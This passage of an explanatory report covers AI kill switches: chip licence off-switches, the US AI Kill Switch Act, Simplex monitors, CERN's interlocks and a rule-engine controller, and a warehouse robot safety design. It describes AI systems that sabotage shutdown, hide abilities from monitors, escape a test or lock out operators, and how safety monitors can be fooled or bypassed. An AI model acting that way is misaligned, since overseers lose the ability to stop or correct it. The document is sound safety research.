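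The company also had commercial reasons to object. Chinese regulators had summoned it days earlier over suspected backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market, and foreign customers may well avoid a processor that the US government could turn off.

Reber did not object to optional software under the customer's control. Nvidia kept to this distinction in December 2025, when it confirmed building optional software that can estimate which country a chip is in. Such a check could help against smuggling, but it is not an off-switch.

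Petrie's design addresses part of the objection. Its security blocks accept no "off" command, so hackers cannot forge one. The chip holds no secret that would unlock others, and outsiders could inspect the finished circuits under a microscope. But hackers who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, and if they destroyed every copy of the key, every chip that depends on it would stop permanently. Petrie recommends backing up the key in several countries and using different keys for different batches of chips.

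Petrie also suggests dividing the power to sign licences among several parties. This protects against key theft but can make deliberate shutdowns easier. If five states hold keys and a licence needs k of their signatures, forging a licence takes k stolen keys and blocking one takes 6 − k refusals. Requiring all five signatures makes forgery very hard but lets any one state shut down every chip by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, no state can shut the chips down alone, but a single stolen key unlocks them all. With k = 3, forging a licence takes three stolen keys and blocking one takes three refusals.

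FlexHEG raises the same concern on a larger scale, acknowledging that a worldwide system for controlling computing power would have "significant potential for abuse". It proposes requiring several major states to approve each rule, so that no government could easily use the system against its political opponents. Another option is to let the devices report on what the chips do without being able to stop them. This would remove the power to shut down other people's computers, but the devices would no longer work as off-switches.

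Reber's strongest point is therefore about the power a switch gives to the people entitled to use it. Better circuits can make the switch harder to hack, but they cannot ensure that those people will use it well.

### Who may order a stop

US law is unclear on who may order a stop. *Lawfare*, an American publication on law and national security, has published two articles on the question since June. The first, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, dealt with the Anthropic restrictions. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises its argument: the government has enormous power to treat advanced AI as a national-security asset, but no coherent legal framework for when to use that power or by what standard. The second article, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026), appeared in October and warned that kill-switch proposals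 leave it dangerously unclear who would trigger one, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

One such proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security trigger the switch, acting through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred.

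The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

- An AI system, or anyone else, sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- It hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Read literally, the last of these could cover many ordinary malfunctions. But the Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, and could be as mild as suspending one account.

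A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company earning the minimum for the bill to apply, $500 million a year from its system, would take in about $1.4 million a day.

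The bill would require a company to have the "technical capability" to stop its model from running, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down. Software could do all of this, so the bill does not require hardware. The obligations fall on companies that offer AI systems to others, so a manufacturer that only sells chips would have none. The text sets no time limit in minutes or hours for a shutdown.

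The bill would only require the department to consider mandating a graduated response, which could include slower operation, less computing power or a switch to an older model. The department would also have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. The sponsors' announcement, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), instead states that developers would have to be able to throttle their systems.

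An opinion piece against the bill, the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), opens with a scenario it attributes to science fiction, in which a rogue AI attacks air traffic control and locks its operators out by changing the passwords on its own servers. A shutdown program that needs one of those passwords would fail, and the bill's wording does not clearly rule out such a program. Chips with Petrie's security blocks would eventually stop unless the AI could also obtain new licences, but by then the attack might have gone on for days.

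The bill might not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, which became public shortly before the bill was introduced. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that covered incidents must happen outside structured testing, while the attack began inside one of OpenAI's tests. The attack also involved a model that OpenAI had not released, and the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines one kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment. But that definition does not settle what counts as "other structured testing".

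At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. House Democrats had elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in early January. If it does not, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

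## Using fixed circuits and software together

Small fixed circuits are easy to verify, while neural networks can recognise people. Engineers who need both usually let a complex program run the machine and add a simpler system that can override it.

### The Simplex architecture

The usual arrangement has two controllers and a monitor. A capable controller that nobody has proved safe, such as a neural network, runs the machine most of the time. A trusted controller performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify. The monitor tracks the machine's state and hands control to the trusted controller before the machine reaches an unsafe state.

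The computer scientist Lui Sha set out this design, called Simplex, in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. Suppose programmers have proved a slow sorting program correct, but not a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small checker confirms that its output is in order and contains exactly the same items as the input. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one does the sorting.

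Motor commands are harder to check because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. The monitor therefore checks only whether the trusted controller could still make the machine safe after the command, and if so, it allows the command.

Suppose the packing arm is moving towards a steel post at 1.5 metres per second. The trusted controller needs 22.5 centimetres to stop it from that speed. If the monitor runs every 10 milliseconds, it also has to allow for whatever the AI does before the next check. At worst, the AI speeds the arm up at 5 metres per second squared. The arm then travels about 1.5 centimetres before the next check and needs about 24 centimetres to brake, so the monitor has to switch controllers when the post is 25.6 centimetres away.

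Sha's main example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The secondary controller uses rules from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older rules can handle.

Both controllers in Simplex are programs, so it doesn't require a fixed circuit, but faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt or delay the trusted part. Sha suggests putting the trusted part in an FPGA, where operating-system faults can't reach it.

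### A learned controller on a delivery robot

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for machines that rely on large general-purpose AI models. A test on a real robot with a much smaller network shows how well Simplex can work and where it can fail.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, used a wheeled robot intended for parcel delivery, which had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. They trained a neural network to imitate a person driving the robot. Their trusted controllers were two versions of a standard path-following method, one that could recover from larger errors and one that recovered faster. A laptop took about 100 minutes per version to calculate the states from which recovery was certain.

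The calculation relied on a simplified model of the robot. In 4,000 simulated runs with the same model, the researchers made the main controller steer the wrong way for three seconds. The monitor looked only one step ahead, or 0.05 seconds, and the robot always stayed within the limit. On the real robot, they caused similar faults on circular tracks:

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Greatest distance from the path |
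|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.68 m |

A monitor that was safe in every simulation let the real robot stray more than 11 metres. The model left out wheel slip and motor delays, which probably explains much of the difference.

To test the neural network, Jäger and colleagues set the monitor to look 0.6 seconds ahead. In three runs on an outdoor track, the robot strayed at most 37, 39 and 41 centimetres. The trusted controllers took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. These results are encouraging, but they come from only three runs. The team chose 0.6 seconds by trial and error, so the original proof doesn't guarantee that it is enough.

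The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The robot moves about 6 millimetres in 4.13 milliseconds at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second. A more accurate model would have helped much more than a faster circuit, which would have gained almost nothing.

### The Large Hadron Collider's two interlocks

The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, ran from 2008 until June 2026, when the CERN laboratory switched it off for a major upgrade (CERN, 2026). Its proton beams carried far more energy than many of its components could survive, so in an emergency the machine had to dump the beam by steering it out of the ring into a block that could absorb it. CERN used both a hardware interlock and a software interlock to trigger the dump.

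*The CERN Beam Interlock System*, by Puccio, Castañeda Serra and colleagues, describes hardware in which about 20 subsystems, including the beam-loss monitors, sent permission signals to 17 controllers around the ring. In each controller, two programmable logic chips separately combined up to 14 signals with AND, so one missing permission was enough to dump the beam. Different engineers wrote the logic for the two chips, though from the same specification.

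The logic responded in about 20 microseconds, but a complete dump takes longer. Podzorny (2024) gives a time budget for one type of fault in the upgraded collider: 100 microseconds for detection, 17 for the local interlock, 123 for the signal to travel around the ring and 178 for the dump itself. The total is 418 microseconds, just under the limit of 450.

Puccio and colleagues report predicted rates of 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ missed dumps per hour, or one in about 35,000 years of continuous running, and one false dump every 46 days. The designers accepted far more false dumps than missed ones, which makes sense when a missed dump could wreck the machine.

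The software interlock was a Java program. Ponce, Wenninger and Wozniak report in *Operational Experience with the LHC Software Interlock System* that it ran some 5,500 checks every two seconds on data from all over the accelerator. A proton went round the ring about 22,000 times in those two seconds, so the program was far too slow to respond to a sudden fault, but it could compare data from systems that were not directly connected. For example, it compared the intensity of the next beam with the settings of a device that an overly strong beam might damage, and blocked the beam if they did not match.

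In 2012, the software interlock triggered 77 dumps, none caused by a failure of the program itself. About a fifth followed communication problems, because the program treated missing data as a danger. Ponce and colleagues call its reliability "remarkably high", but say it will never reach SIL 3, the demanding industrial safety grade that guided the hardware's design.

CERN also uses both kinds of check on the smaller accelerator that feeds the collider, because rigid hardware reliably prevents the most damaging situations and flexible software can handle the accelerator's many operating modes (Massot, 2023). In separate slides, Massot gives reaction times of microseconds for the hardware and hundreds of milliseconds for the software.

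The flexibility of software helped after an incident in April 2024. According to Calia, operators accidentally left a magnet circuit switched off after a test and then injected a weak beam. A superconducting magnet heated up and lost its superconductivity. An existing check compared the circuits' currents with their expected values, but it ignored any circuit that was off. CERN added the missing condition to the software interlock. Minutes from CERN (2024) record a plan to correct the original check too, run both until the end of the year, and then consider removing the extra one.

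CERN is replacing the hardware interlock after "15 years of flawless operation", as Colinet, Bolton and colleagues describe it in *Testing Aspects of the CERN Beam Interlock System Prior to Installation*. The new version involves more than 120,000 lines of firmware and supporting scripts. So even a hardware interlock can depend on a lot of code, although not all of it is part of the safety decision.

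### Signed rules on a separate controller

Unlike a proton beam, an AI might look for ways around its interlocks. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check designed to constrain an AI that intends to cause a catastrophe and knows every detail of the system.

The AI runs on one device and sends its commands to a separate controller, the only device that can operate the motors. The controller runs a rule engine, a program that checks each command against written rules and corrects or rejects commands that break them. For a self-driving car, one rule might reduce a steering angle that is too sharp for the current speed. The rules cannot contain recursion or probabilities, which makes the engine easier to verify.

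People sign the rules on an offline computer, using a secret key that never leaves a chip in a USB device. The system can require several signatures. Before the controller starts, a security chip checks that nobody has altered the controller's software.

To test the rule engine, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, find routes on grid maps with blocked squares. They used ten maps of each size and tested each ten times. On its own, the model succeeded 90% of the time on 3 × 3 maps, 70% on 5 × 5 maps and 10% on 7 × 7 maps. With the rule engine, it succeeded every time. The engine rejected each illegal move and returned an explanation, and the model could then try again. These extra attempts probably account for part of the improvement. The maps also needed only one obvious rule.

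In other tests, the controller blocked an altered rule engine or rule file from loading. It also stopped another program from opening the connection to the motors.

The design depends on three assumptions. The AI and the machine it controls must run on physically separate devices. The AI may attack through software and networks, but it cannot physically bypass the controller, for example by getting a robot to solder a wire around it. People must be able to write rules that prevent unacceptable harm when the controller enforces them.

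The assumption about rules is the most demanding. Wang and colleagues offer a formal proof that the controller will send only acceptable commands, but the proof assumes that a suitable set of rules exists and that people have signed it. The proof therefore supports the claim that the controller follows the signed rules, but not that the rules are good. The researchers treat the quality of the rules as a governance question and note that people can update them as new risks appear.

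Signed software can also contain mistakes, because a valid signature shows only that nobody has changed the program since it was signed. The prototype's controller runs Linux, and an AI might find a command that exploits a bug in the signed software. A torque circuit between the controller and the motor would still limit the damage.

### NVIDIA's safety platform for robots

The chip maker NVIDIA offers Halos for Robotics, which combines safety hardware with AI monitoring. According to the company, its computer module includes a "safety island", a processor that has its own power, clocks and connections and is physically isolated from the processors running AI. The island runs programs, so it is not a fixed circuit. Agility Robotics is using the platform in the system that detects people near its robot Digit.

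One of NVIDIA's reference designs adds cameras around the workplace. An AI system uses them to locate people and vehicles, while a second monitor checks for blocked lenses, lost connections and unfamiliar conditions such as dim lighting. The safety island receives the results and can stop a robot, change its speed or temporarily mute the robot's own safety system.

NVIDIA gives the example of an autonomous forklift loading a trailer. The forklift's sensors may mistake the trailer's walls and cargo for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. If the cameras show no workers in the loading area, the island mutes the forklift's safety system while the forklift is inside the trailer. When a worker enters the area or a camera's picture deteriorates, the island turns the system back on.

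The company says this gives higher throughput and more reliable protection than onboard sensors alone. The testing organisation TÜV Rheinland inspected the safety concept, but NVIDIA's announcement gives no measured error rates. Muting is the weak point because, although the image monitor might detect dim lighting, the AI could still miss a worker in a clear image. The safety island would then mute the forklift's protection as programmed.

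### Dividing the checks for a warehouse robot

Suppose the company mounts its packing arm on a wheeled base that can drive at 1.5 metres per second. A language model turns workers' requests, such as "take the blue cartons to bay 4", into a list of tasks. A motion planner, a separate program, works out the route and the arm's movements. One reasonable way to divide the safety checks is:

| Risk | Suitable check | What it reads | What happens on a trip |
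|---|---|---|---|
| The arm exceeds its force limit | Fixed circuit | Its own torque sensor | The arm loses power and brakes until a person resets it |
| The robot drives too fast near people | Fixed circuit, with a program that slows the robot earlier | Forward laser scanner and wheel-speed sensors | The base stops |
| The robot heads for a forbidden zone | Rule engine with signed rules | Map, position and planned route | The engine rejects the route or stops the robot before the boundary |
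| The planner stalls | Hardware watchdog timer | Numbered messages from the motion planner | The robot makes a controlled stop, with a hardware deadline for cutting the power |
| Someone gives a harmful instruction | Second AI model and a supervisor | The request and the proposed tasks | The task waits until the supervisor approves or cancels it |

The torque circuit can enforce the force limit. If the circuit trips while the arm has someone trapped, the brakes will hold the arm in place, so it also needs a manual brake release.

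The speed rule depends on how much space the robot needs to stop. If a person walks towards it at speed w, the scanner must detect them at a distance of at least

d = v × t + v²/(2a) + w × (t + v/a)

where v is the robot's speed, t the delay before it brakes and a its braking rate. The last term is the distance the person walks before the robot has stopped. With a delay of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2 metres per second squared and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the robot needs 2.2 metres at full speed and 0.8 metres at half a metre per second.

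The circuit could therefore stop the robot if anything comes within 2.3 metres while the robot is driving faster than half a metre per second, or within 0.8 metres at any speed. The program should start slowing the robot when a person is about 4.1 metres away, so that the circuit doesn't constantly stop it. If the program fails, the circuit still stops the robot in time.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested similar speed zones on a small rover, but used a program for the safety check. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the program ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the AI's speed commands, the program slowed the rover near walls, and the rover finished the course without a collision. The corridor was only about 2 metres wide, so they kept the side zones small because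 larger zones would have caused many false stops. A warehouse robot would have the same problem between shelves, so its scanner should mainly cover the path ahead.

Forbidden zones change when the company moves its shelves, so signed rules are more practical than wiring. However, the rule engine relies on the robot's estimated position, and an error of a metre could let the robot drive off a loading dock. The company should add a downward-facing sensor that stops the wheels through a fixed circuit when it detects the dock's edge.

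The watchdog should monitor the motion planner rather than the language model, which may take several seconds to answer a request. The robot can safely finish an approved route while it waits. Each message from the planner to the watchdog needs a new number, so that a frozen planner cannot pass the check by repeating its last message.

Harmful instructions are the hardest to detect. "Stack these pallets in front of the fire exit" requires no excessive force or speed. The company can add a rule against leaving anything near an exit once somebody thinks of it. But "put the bleach next to the acid" is dangerous only because of what the containers hold, and no practical list would cover every such case. A second AI model might recognise the danger, but a misleading request could fool both. The force and speed circuits would then still protect people near the robot, but they would not keep the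 chemicals apart.

### Keeping the checks independent

Two checks are much safer than one only if the same fault is unlikely to disable both. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* notes that Canadian nuclear regulation requires a plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems. For the warehouse robot, this means separate sensors, power supplies and ways of cutting the power.

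The AI and the safety program on Nesti and colleagues' rover ran on the same chip and used distances from the same laser scanner. A hypervisor, a program that divides a computer between several operating systems, separated them and protected the safety program from an attack on the AI's side. But a faulty scanner would have given both wrong distances. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor to avoid such shared faults.

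If the safety circuit and the AI's computer share a power supply, a voltage surge could make the computer malfunction and also leave the circuit's output stuck on "allow". A loss of power is less dangerous, because spring-applied brakes then stop the robot. The circuit therefore needs its own protected supply, and it should signal "allow" with regular pulses, which a stuck output cannot produce. It also needs its own contactor, because if the circuit and the program rely on the same one and its contacts weld together, neither can cut the power.

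Separating the circuit from the software is not enough if the circuit still depends on software to trigger it. Sudhakar's proposed FPGA relies on an AI's classification of the camera image, so if the AI mistakes a person for a carton, the circuit carries out the action for a carton. The signal also omits the AI's confidence, so the circuit cannot distinguish a guess from a confident answer.

CERN connected its two interlocks in a better way. The software's permission was one more input to the hardware's AND, so in simplified form the rule was:

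allow = hardware permits ∧ software permits

The software could dump the beam but could not override the hardware. With NVIDIA's muting, by contrast, an all-clear from the AI can switch off another safeguard.

The way a fixed circuit and an AI are combined can greatly affect how often a robot fails to detect a person. Suppose the robot's laser scanner misses one person in 10,000, its AI misses one in 1,000, and their errors are independent. If the robot moves only when both indicate that the area is clear, it misses one person in 10 million. If the AI's all-clear mutes the scanner, the scanner can't catch the AI's mistakes, so the robot misses at least one person in 1,000. Requiring both all-clears also causes more unnecessary stops.

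People sometimes need to override a check. CERN's hardware interlock let operators bypass up to half of its inputs, but only while the beam was too weak to do damage. A separate signal, based on the beam's intensity and energy, cancelled these bypasses as soon as the beam became dangerous. Similarly, a forklift could have a circuit that reads the wheel speed directly and allows muting only below, say, a quarter of a metre per second.

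CERN also tested its hardware interlock before every fill of the collider and checked its response after every emergency dump. The warehouse company could run a similar test before each shift. A technician would switch off all the AI software and drive the robot towards a dummy by remote control. If the robot doesn't stop, the circuit is either broken or dependent on software it should work without.
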